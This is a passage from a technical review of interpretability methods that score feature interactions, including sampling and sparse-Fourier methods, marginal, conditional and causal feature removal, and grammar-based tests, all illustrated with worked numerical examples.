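| 10 | 112 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 212 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 422 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 932 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 10,102 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With five features, ArchDetect saves no calls, since its two contexts already cover every combination. The savings grow quickly as features are added. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.7 seconds per call in an experiment where each call made a language model answer 120 exam questions. At that speed, ArchDetect's 212 calls for 14 features would take six minutes, while testing all 16,384 combinations would take nearly eight hours. Testing the million or so combinations of 20 features would take about three weeks.

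ArchDetect needs little computation because it uses only two contexts, not because it forbids overlap. Möbius coefficients for single features and pairs need only the outputs with at most two features present. For 14 features that is 106 calls, half as many as ArchDetect makes, and the pairs can overlap freely. But these coefficients leave out larger terms such as −pab. Scoring overlapping sets takes a lot of computation when the scores average over all contexts, as the Shapley-based indices do, or when they cover sets of every size. A partition avoids the computation for sets of every size because one call with a merged set switched on captures all the terms inside it together.

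### The cost of reading the result

The number of model calls is a poor guide to the length of the explanation. Ordinary Shapley values for 14 features require 16,384 outputs but give 14 scores. The same outputs are enough to compute 105 scores for single features and pairs, 469 if triples are included, or 16,383 for all nonempty sets. Setting a maximum order shortens the list but does not reduce the computation that exact Shapley scores require.

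A partition keeps the list of interactions short, but a long list is only a problem if many of its entries matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, reports that the vast majority of the interactions it measured were close to zero. It also suggests computing interactions only among a few important inputs, which reduces both the number of model calls and the number of interactions to read, if one can pick those inputs beforehand.

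### Estimating the scores from a sample

A Shapley interaction score is a weighted sum of all 2ⁿ outputs, so one can estimate it from a random sample of them. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) does this for a broad class of interaction indices, with guarantees on approximation quality. For each score, the method multiplies every sampled output by its weight, divides by the probability of drawing that output, and averages the results, so every model call contributes to every score.

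The estimates can be very noisy. Take the pair {p,a} in the version of the example with −pab, where the correct score is 1.5. If all eight combinations are equally likely, each draw contributes one of these amounts:

| Features drawn | p | p, a | p, b | p, a, b | any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | −4 | 12 | −16 | 20 | 0 |

The draws average 1.5, but their standard deviation is about 10, so reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take roughly 10,000 draws, whereas eight calls give the exact answer. Sampling is only useful when there are far too many combinations to try them all.

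Larger sets make the noise worse. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for this kind of estimator when all subset sizes are equally likely. For a fixed number of calls and a fixed range of outputs, the bound on the variance grows with log n for single features, with n for pairs and with n² for triples. The paper describes SHAP-IQ as fast but inaccurate, and KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits all the scores at once by regression, as more accurate but requiring too many calls. With 100 features there are 5,050 scores to fit at order two and 166,750 at order three, and an ordinary regression needs at least that many outputs.

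### SPEX: looking only for the large interactions

Long texts require a stronger assumption. A text of 1,000 words has more than eight trillion sets of five words, too many for a method to list. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few sets matter and that those sets are small. It looks for the strong interactions without going through the rest.

SPEX uses *Fourier coefficients* instead of Möbius coefficients. To calculate the Fourier coefficient for a set of features, one averages the output over all combinations that contain an even number of its members, subtracts the average over those that contain an odd number, and halves the result. For {p,a} in the original example, this gives (2.25 − 1.25)/2 = 0.5. Fourier coefficients average the outputs, whereas Möbius coefficients add and subtract individual outputs, which can magnify small errors. Formulas convert a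 full set of Fourier coefficients into any of the indices discussed earlier.

The search has four steps:

1. SPEX chooses a structured family of 2ᵇ masks, which are patterns of present and absent features, and runs the model on each. A Fourier transform of these outputs gives 2ᵇ sums, each of which adds up many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
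2. It repeats the runs after flipping chosen features in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features, so the pattern of signs works like a barcode for the set.
3. It reads the barcode with an error-correcting code from digital communications, which tolerates some wrong signs, and estimates the size of the coefficient.
4. It subtracts that coefficient from every sum that includes it. This may leave another sum with only one large coefficient, so SPEX decodes again until it finds nothing new.

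The result is a *surrogate*, a simpler function that approximates the model. Two interactions can contain the same parent because each interaction has its own barcode.

In the main experiments, b was 8 and SPEX used three families of masks. Kang and colleagues list 21,504 calls for inputs of 12 to 36 features, 31,488 for 93 to 215, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. For 14 features, this is more than the 16,384 possible combinations, so trying them all would be simpler. From 177 features on, SPEX needs fewer calls than ArchDetect, which tests every pair. At 1,000 features, SPEX needs 43,008 calls and ArchDetect needs 1,001,002. For long inputs, a method that allows overlap can therefore need fewer calls than one that forbids it, if the sparsity assumption holds.

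Kang and colleagues tested how well the surrogate predicted a model's outputs on 10,000 random masks per text. These are the average R² values for film reviews. LIME scores only single words, and Faith-Banzhaf is a relative of Faith-Shap that gives every combination equal weight:

| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, highest order they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 (order 4) |
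| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews means little, because SPEX had enough calls to cover most or all of their combinations. On short inputs, methods that list every set do about as well. SPEX's advantage is that it still runs on long inputs, although less accurately. Its results on question answering were weaker. For paragraphs of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX scored 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the best single-word method.

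For the longest reviews, SPEX found only 82 coefficients on average. That may reflect real sparsity, but SPEX forms only 768 sums at this setting, which also limits how many coefficients it can find. Its R² was 0.71, so it evidently missed some of the model's behavior.

Large sets can still be informative. GPT-4o mini nearly always failed a modified trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people. SPEX found a four-way interaction between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with a synonym changed little, while replacing all four words almost eliminated the failures. They don't report what happened when they replaced only "pulling" and "lever", so it is unclear whether all four words were necessary.

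### Does a shared parent fit the sparsity assumption?

A parent that forms a separate pair with each child suits a sparse representation, because each child adds only one Möbius coefficient. With k children, there are up to 2k + 2 Fourier coefficients, since each pair also contributes to its members' coefficients and to the constant. For 13 children, that is at most 28 of the 16,384 possible coefficients.

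When a parent saturates, so that later children add less, larger sets can also have non-zero coefficients. Suppose p has no effect alone, and each child closes half of the remaining gap between the output and 1. With p present, the output is 0 without children, 0.5 with one, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. The Möbius coefficient is 0.5 for p with one child, −0.25 with two and 0.125 with three, and the signs keep alternating. Thirteen children produce 8,191 non-zero coefficients, with sets of every size from two to 14. Ignoring the larger sets would cause a large error, because the pairs alone add up to 6.5 while the full output is just below 1.

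The Fourier coefficients of this function look misleadingly sparse because a random mask keeps about half the children, which is enough to bring the output close to 1 whenever p is present. A surrogate with only a constant and p therefore explains 99.7% of the variation across all masks. It predicts about 0.98 for p alone, where the true output is 0, but only one in 8,192 of the masks that keep p removes all the children. A sparse method could thus achieve a high R² without finding any interaction between p and its children.

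### ProxySPEX: do large interactions come with their subsets?

ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls by adding the assumption that subsets of an important interaction tend to be important too. *CUBE* (2025) cites statistical models with this kind of hierarchy constraint from as early as 2010.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are decision trees built one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest ones. It can refit those coefficients to the original outputs if this improves the predictions.

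Decision trees are well suited to features that share a parent. A single tree can reproduce the three-feature example. It first checks whether p is present and returns 0 if it isn't. If p is present, the tree checks a and b and returns 1, 3, 4 or 6. The coefficients extracted from this tree would be nonzero for both overlapping pairs and zero for the three-way interaction.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words. On film reviews and image captions, they report that ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, partly because fitting trees takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, a sparse regression on single features. About 200 coefficients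 were enough on the two tasks where they checked, though that is still a lot for a person to read.

The hierarchy assumption was tested by listing the sets with the largest coefficients and removing one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also on the list. Nearly every set could be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list. A stricter test, which required every subset to be on the list, gave lower results as the list grew longer.

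These results support the use of trees, but they come from only 20 inputs across two tasks, and the coefficients were computed from SPEX surrogates with an R² above 0.9, not from the full value functions. Fourier coefficients also tend to be hierarchical even when Möbius coefficients are not. For example, the function 6pab has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, for the set of all three features, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have a size of 0.75. The hierarchy in the Fourier coefficients is therefore not evidence that a large three-way Möbius coefficient usually comes with large pairwise ones.

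The assumption can also fail outright. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues built a function from ten random sets of five features. It has Fourier coefficients for those sets but none for their subsets, and boosted trees performed poorly on it.

### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees' mistakes

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also trains trees on sampled outputs, but it can correct some of the trees' errors. It first computes the trees' interaction scores exactly, which takes one pass over the leaves for each set of features. By comparison, the number of Fourier coefficients that ProxySPEX extracts can grow exponentially with tree depth. ProxySHAP then samples the differences between the model and the trees to estimate what the trees' scores miss.

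The correction works because the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' outputs are usually smaller than the outputs themselves. Suppose the trees learn p + 2pa + 3pb but miss −pab. Their output is then 1 too high when all three features are present and correct otherwise. They give {p,a} a score of 2, which needs a correction of −0.5. Single-draw estimates of the correction have a standard deviation of about 1.3, compared with about 10 for the full score, so a typical error of 0.1 takes about 175 draws instead of 10,000.

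With more features or larger sets, the noise the correction adds can outweigh its benefit. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of up to k features. On image and caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features, the correction made the method about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

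Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets. It also ran with more than 1,000 features. In many of the tests on tabular data, the models being explained were boosted trees, which may favour ProxySHAP because it also uses trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage persisted for language models, image models and other models without trees.

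ProxySHAP's sampling should also help with a saturating parent, because it makes all subset sizes equally likely. With 14 features, about 6.7% of its draws contain exactly two features, compared with 0.6% when all subsets are equally likely. The training data for the trees therefore includes more subsets with p and a single child, where no other children mask that child's effect.

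## What changes when the shared dependence lies in the data?

Replacing absent features with a fixed baseline does not account for how features occur together, so the scores for p, a and b are the same whether a and b always accompany p in the data or never do. Many methods instead replace an absent feature with values from a dataset and average the resulting outputs. These methods require a rule for whether the values must be consistent with the remaining features. When several features have a common cause, this rule can determine whether an explanation contains an interaction.

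### Two ways to remove a feature

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house on the coast, and we want to know its output without the feature "proximity to the ocean". *Interventional* removal, also called marginal removal, draws a proximity from the whole dataset. The model may then receive the coordinates of a beach together with the proximity of an inland town. *Observational* or conditional removal draws only from houses whose remaining features match, so the replacement will also be close to the ocean. If S is the set of features that remain, the two value functions are

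$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

They are equal when the features are independent.

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, present the choice as one between explaining the model and explaining the data. Marginal removal is the natural choice for questions about the model, because a feature that the model doesn't use gets a score of zero, and two features whose effects it only adds together have no interaction. Its weakness is extrapolation, since breaking the dependence between features means running the model on inputs that are rare or absent in the data, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

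Conditional removal avoids such inputs. König and colleagues use it to learn about the process that generated the data, a purpose for which they consider marginal draws unsuitable. Conditional removal is harder to compute, since each set S needs its own conditional distribution. According to *Causal SHAP* (2025), this is why SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, approximates conditional averages with independent draws.

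### A parent with two exact copies

Let p be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let a and b be exact copies of p. The model is a + b, so it doesn't use p. We want to explain the case where all three features are +1 and the output is 2.

| Features kept | none | p | a | b | p, a | p, b | a, b | p, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

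With marginal removal, a and b get a Shapley value of 1 each, p gets 0, and no pair interacts. With conditional removal, any one feature reveals the other two, so the first feature added gets the full 2. Averaged over all orders, each feature, including p, gets 2/3.

If a and b are the only players, conditional removal gives them 1 each, but their interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though the model is additive. The interaction is negative because the two features carry the same information, so knowing both adds 2 less than one would expect from knowing each alone. It describes redundancy in the data, not a joint effect in the function.

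The scores also depend on columns that the model ignores. Deleting p from the dataset raises a's conditional score from 2/3 to 1, and adding more copies would lower it below 2/3. A method that merges interacting pairs would put all three features in one set, because every pair has a joint effect of −2 when the third feature is absent.

Marginal removal can give equally awkward scores. When a and b are always equal, the model 11a − 9b makes the same predictions as a + b, but marginal removal scores a at 11 and b at −9. Those scores describe the function correctly, but they come from inputs that never occur in the data, such as a = +1 and b = −1. If nothing in training favored one function over the other, the large scores reflect an arbitrary choice. Conditional removal gives both models the same scores.

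The three-feature example shows what is at stake for a shared parent. Suppose p is now 0 or 1 with equal chance and a and b copy it, while the model is still p + 2pa + 3pb. The pair columns give the joint effect with the third feature absent:

| Removal | p | a | b | p with a | p with b | a with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
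| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The marginal scores are half as large as the baseline scores because the average output is 3 instead of 0, but p is still the feature with two partners. Conditional removal makes all three features look alike because each is a perfect substitute for the others in the data, so it can't show which one is the parent in the model.

### One formula for all three kinds of removal

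Functional ANOVA, a tool from statistics, writes a function as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. The term for a set S is the average output with the features in S held fixed, minus the terms of all smaller sets inside S:

$$f_S(x)=\int f(x)\,dP(x_{\text{rest}})-\sum_{T\subset S}f_T(x)$$

Fumagalli and colleagues show that baseline, marginal and conditional removal differ only in the distribution P. Baseline removal puts all of P's weight on one value. Marginal removal uses the distribution of the absent features, and conditional removal uses their distribution given the features that remain. At a given input, the terms f_S are the Möbius coefficients of the corresponding value function. The coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 in the three-feature example are therefore the baseline case of a more general decomposition.

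For a linear model, marginal removal gives the same result as using the feature means as a baseline. In the copied-parent example those means are zero, so a baseline of zeros also gives scores of 0, 1 and 1, even though no feature takes the value zero.

Conditional removal treats linear models differently. For the function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with normally distributed features, Fumagalli and colleagues derive the interaction term

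$$f_{12}^{\text{cond}}=-\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\left[\frac{\beta_2(x_1-\mu_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_1)}+\frac{\beta_1(x_2-\mu_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_2)}\right]$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. The baseline and marginal versions are zero. The formula also holds for the copied features, because the average of b given a is exactly a, and it gives −2 there. The effect doesn't require exact copies. If both coefficients and both variances are 1 and both features are one unit above their means, a correlation of 0.5 gives an interaction of −1 and a correlation of −0.5 gives +1. If one feature is a unit above its mean and the other a unit below, the interaction is zero whatever the correlation. The sign and size of such an interaction therefore vary from case to case, while the model is the same plain sum throughout.

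### Separating interaction from dependence

Conditional interaction scores mix joint effects in the function with redundancy in the data. König and colleagues developed a decomposition called DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies) to separate them. It applies to a whole dataset rather than one prediction, and to the best possible predictor of an outcome Y rather than a particular trained model. It is therefore used to explain why two groups of features in the data predict Y better or worse together than one would expect from each group alone.

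The starting point is the *predictive power* v(S), the part of the outcome's variance that the features in S can explain. For two groups J and K, the *cooperative impact* is the power of both together minus the sum of their separate powers. DIP then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the best additive approximation g_J + g_K, in which each function uses only one of the groups. Interactions within a group are allowed.
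2. The *pure interaction* h is what remains of the best predictor after subtracting this approximation. Neither group alone can predict anything about h.
3. The variance of h is the *interaction surplus*.
4. The rest of the cooperative impact comes from dependence between g_J and g_K.

The result is

$$v(J\cup K)-v(J)-v(K)=\operatorname{Var}(h)-\text{cross-predictability}-\text{covariance}$$

*Cross-predictability* is the variance of each group's function that the other group could also explain. It is never negative, so it can only reduce the cooperative impact. The *covariance* term is twice the covariance of g_J and g_K, and it can be positive or negative.

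For Y = a + b with exact copies, each feature alone explains a variance of 4, and both together also explain 4, so the cooperative impact is −4. DIP attributes all of it to dependence and none to interaction, because an additive function fits perfectly. The division of the 4 between cross-predictability and covariance is not unique here, since König and colleagues' uniqueness proof for discrete features requires every combination of values to be possible, and exact copies don't meet that condition. Conditioning on the remaining features therefore doesn't have to create interactions in additive models. The −2 arose because the conditional version of functional ANOVA subtracts averages that overlap, whereas DIP first lets the additive part explain as much variance as it can.

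#### When the two forces cancel

König and colleagues also show that predictive power alone can't reveal these forces. They take

$$Y=X_1+X_2+cX_1X_2$$

where both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In one version, c and the covariance between the features are both zero. In the other, c = √6 and the covariance is 0.5. Their formulas give these values, with shares of the total variance in brackets:

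| | No interaction or dependence | c = √6, covariance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 2 (1.00) | 10.5 (1.00) |
| X₁ alone | 1 (0.50) | 5.25 (0.50) |
| X₂ alone | 1 (0.50) | 5.25 (0.50) |
| Interaction surplus | 0 | 2.70 (0.26) |
| Cross-predictability | 0 | 0.74 (0.07) |
| Covariance term | 0 | 1.96 (0.19) |

In the second version, the interaction adds 2.70 and the dependence removes 0.74 + 1.96 = 2.70. Every subset therefore has the same share of the variance as in the version without interaction or dependence, so any interaction index that uses only these shares returns zero in both. The features in the second version appear additive, although they interact and overlap strongly.

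The size of a pure interaction also depends on the data. In the second version, the term √6·X₁X₂ has a variance of 7.5, but the interaction surplus is only 2.70. Because the two features tend to have similar values, their product resembles X₁² and X₂², and an additive function of those squares can approximate much of it. The lower figure makes sense for a question about prediction but would be misleading for a question about the model, since the coefficient of the product is the same at any correlation.

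#### Redundancy and its opposite

Dependent features are only sometimes redundant. König and colleagues compare two rules for awarding exam points, neither of which includes interactions. In the first, doing homework and studying for at least ten hours are worth 4 points each, and students tend to do both or neither. In the second, doing homework is worth 4 points and attending a review session is worth 2, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session.

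| | Homework and study time | Homework and review session |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the same value for both features | 75% | 25% |
| Power of homework alone | 9 | 2.25 |
| Power of the other feature alone | 9 | 0 |
| Power of both | 12 | 3 |
| Cross-predictability | 2 | 1.25 |
| Covariance term | 4 | −2 |
| Cooperative impact | −6 | +0.75 |

The review session adds two points for everyone who attends, but attendance alone has no predictive power. Students who attend are also less likely to have done the homework, and the two effects cancel. The benefit of the session becomes visible once homework is known. Cooperative impact can therefore be positive when the model has no interaction, or negative when its features do not work against each other.

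Features can also be strongly correlated yet share no information about the outcome. In another example from the paper, two numbers from 0 to 99 always have the same first digit, but their last digits are independent, and the outcome is the sum of those last digits. The numbers are highly correlated, but the dependence terms are zero.

#### Results on real data

König and colleagues applied DIP to LOCO (leave one covariate out) scores for a dataset of 6,496 wines with quality ratings. LOCO measures how much predictive power a model loses when retrained without a given feature. It ranked density and residual sugar highest and scored citric acidity near zero. The decomposition showed that residual sugar predicts little alone and is useful mainly together with other features, as with the review session. Denser wines received worse ratings, while sugar had almost no overall correlation with quality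 (−0.03). Among wines of similar density, however, that correlation averaged 0.17. Because sweeter wines also tend to be denser (a correlation of 0.55), the two opposing effects partly cancel unless both features are known. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself, but other features, especially volatile acidity, supplied much the same information.

In data on house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, income was redundant in the same way as proximity to the ocean. It predicted prices well on its own but had a low LOCO score because it shared its contribution with other features.

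These results make a good case that one score per feature is ambiguous. They rest on boosted additive models trained to approximate the best predictor, so an interaction that those models missed would not appear. The amount of interaction also depends on the comparison. When König and colleagues paired residual sugar with one other feature, interactions mattered more than when they added it to all the others, because other features could partly replace the interactions.

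DIP compares two groups at a time, so it doesn't separate a parent's partners by itself. If the inputs of the three-feature example are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, comparing p with {a,b} gives an interaction surplus of 0.8125. The interaction between p and a contributes 0.25 and the one between p and b contributes 0.5625, but the comparison returns only the sum. Finding each child's contribution requires pairwise comparisons.

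### Which features carry a shared signal?

LOCO gives a and b zero each in the copied-parent example, because dropping either one alone loses no predictive information. These scores are right for someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting, as long as they don't drop both, but they are a poor guide to where the predictive information is. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) treats these as separate questions and proposes a score for the second.

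Their method, DFI, first maps the observed features to new variables that are independent of each other. It measures how much each new variable matters for the prediction, then passes this importance back to the observed features according to how strongly each one changes with the new variable. For exact copies, one new variable carries the whole signal. If Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus noise and both features equal U, Du and colleagues get

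$$\text{LOCO}=0\ \text{for both},\qquad \text{DFI}=(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2\operatorname{Var}(U)\ \text{for both}$$

With the numbers from the copied-parent example, a, b and p each get a score of 4, although the outcome's total variance is 4. Du and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean that a feature is indispensable or that it adds anything once another feature is known. They mention language as one application. Words are often predictable from their context, so a predictable word may be scored as redundant under a measure of added information even though it contributes to the prediction.

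The choice of map also affects the result. For normally distributed features and a linear model, Du and colleagues recover a classical decomposition by Genizi (1993), whose scores add up to the explained variance. With two almost identical features and coefficients of 1, that decomposition gives each feature about 2 instead of 4. Both are reasonable descriptions of a shared signal, but they differ by a factor of two for nearly the same data. Du and colleagues accept this and describe DFI as a family of measures that depend on the cost function, the distribution of the new variables and a smoothing parameter.

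In DFI, the importance of a new variable includes every interaction it takes part in. A pairwise interaction therefore counts once for each of its two variables and is not reported separately. DFI shows where a signal is measurable, while DIP explains why features predict better or worse together.

### Suppressor variables

A common cause makes its effects redundant. The reverse arrangement, in which two causes share one effect, can make an irrelevant feature look important. *cc-Shapley* illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

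$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise}$$

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which 15% of patients do. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But a good predictor should use C, because a large breakfast explains a high reading without diabetes. According to the paper's approximate formula, a glucose value of 120 implies a diabetes probability of about 77% after an intake of 20, but only about 0.5% after an intake of 60.

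C is a *suppressor variable*. It helps the prediction by removing noise from another feature, although on its own it carries no information about the outcome. Statisticians have used the term in several partly conflicting ways. *cc-Shapley* applies it to any feature whose connection to the outcome runs through a collider, which is a variable with two incoming arrows, such as G. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes.

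Ordinary Shapley values with conditional removal give large breakfasts negative scores. Reading these scores as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes would be absurd. Marginal removal doesn't fix the problem, because the predictor does lower its output when C rises. On the log-odds scale, the predictor is 0.4G − 0.16C plus a constant, with no interaction. The negative score for C therefore describes the model correctly and is wrong only as a statement about diabetes.

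*cc-Shapley* changes the question to the second one. It scores a feature X by how much observing it changes the expected outcome when someone has *set* the other features instead of observing them:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\operatorname{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\operatorname{do}(S)]$$

The notation do(S) stands for an intervention that forces the features in S to take given values, cutting them off from their usual causes. If G is set this way, it no longer contains information about breakfast or diabetes, so C gets zero. G's score still includes the benefit of knowing C. However, the scores may not add up to the prediction, because the formula treats the feature under study differently from the others.

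In a second synthetic example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. In a real dataset of protein concentrations, the protein PKC had a slight positive relation to the target when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the positive relation. The synthetic results are convincing because the causes are known. The protein result is weaker because the main sign of success is agreement with the single-feature relation, which is insufficient in general, according to the paper.

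### Causal Shapley methods

The word "interventional" has two meanings in this literature. In marginal removal, it refers to setting one of the model's inputs while leaving the others unchanged. In causal methods, it refers to changing a feature in the world, which also changes whatever that feature affects.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, explain the difference with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose we keep only an employee's education. Marginal removal draws seniority without regard to education, although education affects seniority. Conditional removal allows for that effect, but it also changes the likely age, as if a degree could make someone older. A causal value function passes the change to seniority and leaves age alone. For an outcome Y it is

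$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\operatorname{do}(X_S=x_S)]$$

and the resulting scores are called do-Shapley values. They say how much each feature contributes by causing the outcome, directly or through other features. A feature that is not among the outcome's direct or indirect causes always gets zero.

One can apply the same rule to a model's output. In the copied-parent example, the scores then depend on which feature causes the others:

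| Value function | p | a | b | p with a | p with b | a with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Causal, p causes a and b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Causal, a causes p and b | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If p is the cause, setting it to +1 sets both children to +1 and produces the full output of 2. Setting only a produces 1, because b still varies as usual. The pair scores then have the same pattern as in the three-feature example, where p interacts with each child but the children don't interact with each other. Here the pattern comes entirely from the causal relationships in the data, because the model still only adds a and b. The scores between p and each child are negative because setting a child adds nothing once its parent is set. So a causal value function can reveal a shared parent in the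 data, but these scores don't show interactions in the model.

A chain of three variables gives a similar result. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), X affects M, M affects Y, and a model predicts M as 0.5X + 0.5Y. The prediction is 0.5 with no features known and 1 with X = 1 known. When only Y = 1 is known, conditional removal gives 0.889, because a high Y suggests a high X. Causal removal gives 0.75, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Switching from conditional to causal removal therefore lowers Y's Shapley value from 0.19 to 0.125 and shrinks the interaction between X and Y from −0.39 to −0.25. The interaction remains even though the model is additive. When the model predicts Y from X and M instead, the two kinds of removal give identical scores.

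The names of these methods are also inconsistent across papers. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses "do-Shapley value" and "causal Shapley value" interchangeably, while *cc-Shapley* uses the first for explaining the real outcome and the second for explaining the model's output. In the breakfast example, do-Shapley gives both features zero because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values give C a negative score because changing C changes the model's output. *cc-Shapley* calls that score false, which is fair only if the goal is to learn about diabetes rather than about the model.

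All these methods require information about which features affect which. Parafita and colleagues assume a known causal graph. They train one causal model of the data and use it to estimate every value v(S). Earlier work needed a separate formula and separately trained models for each set S. They also reduce the number of sets to evaluate, although exact computation can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

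*Causal SHAP* instead learns the graph from data. It first looks for causal relations between pairs of features, then estimates the possible effects. Because several graphs can fit the same data equally well, it may return several possible effects. In the extreme case of the copied parent, p, a and b are always equal, so no amount of observation can show whether p causes a and b or a causes p and b. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether p should get 1 or 0.

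## How did the methods fare when tested against grammar?

To judge an interaction score, we need to know which features really interact in the model, and for most trained models nobody knows. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained small networks to recognise artificial languages with known rules. They checked whether each method could recover those rules from the networks, and repeated the test on English sentences with a larger language model.

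### Networks trained on known rules

In the simplest language, the Identity Rule, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same. The remaining symbols do not matter, so only the first two should interact. The second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as ([]), where each bracket has one partner. A third language consists of palindromes, in which each symbol in the first half has one counterpart in the second.

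The networks had to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with one altered symbol. They were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. Each had a single layer of 20 units, and all reached 100% accuracy on the training and test strings. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave similar results.

A network could solve the Dyck-2 task by counting brackets and ignoring how they nest, because changing one bracket always upsets the balance between "(" and ")" or between "[" and "]". This is an exception to Jumelet and Zuidema's argument that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the grammatical rules. Still, the results suggest that the LSTM learned more than counting. Several methods reliably ranked a bracket's true partner first, which they couldn't have done if the network only counted, because the third and fourth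 brackets in (()) are interchangeable to such a network.

### Average relative rank

An interaction method produces a table with one score for each pair of inputs. *Average relative rank* (ARR) measures how high the correct partners rank in it:

$$\text{ARR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal I}\frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}$$

Here 𝓘 is the set of correct pairs, Γᵢ is the row of scores for input i, and R gives each score's rank, starting from 0 for the lowest. The published definition lets ranks run up to N − 1, but each input is scored against only N − 1 others, so the highest possible rank is N − 2. The calculations below divide by the highest possible rank, so that the top-ranked input gets 1.

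Take "I mixed the sugar into the butter", an example from the English test. The parent of "sugar" is "mixed". Suppose a method gives "sugar" these scores with the other six words:

| | I | mixed | the (first) | into | the (second) | butter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The parent has rank 4 out of a possible 5, so this row contributes 0.8. Averaging over all words with a parent gives the sentence's ARR. One method scored 0.93 on this sentence, as would happen if the parent ranked first for four of the six words and second for the other two. A random ranking gives about 0.5.

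In the three-feature example, the Shapley-Taylor scores are 2 for p with a, 3 for p with b and 0 for a with b. p ranks first for both children, so the ARR is 1. The test can handle a shared parent because it uses only the children's rows. In p's row, a and b would both be correct, but only one can rank first, so even perfect scores would average 0.5 there.

ARR also ranks interactions by their signed scores. If a parent weakens the effect of its child, their interaction is negative and ranks near the bottom. For p + 8pa − 3pb, p ranks last among b's interactions, and the ARR falls to 0.5 even though the scores are correct.

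### Results on the artificial languages

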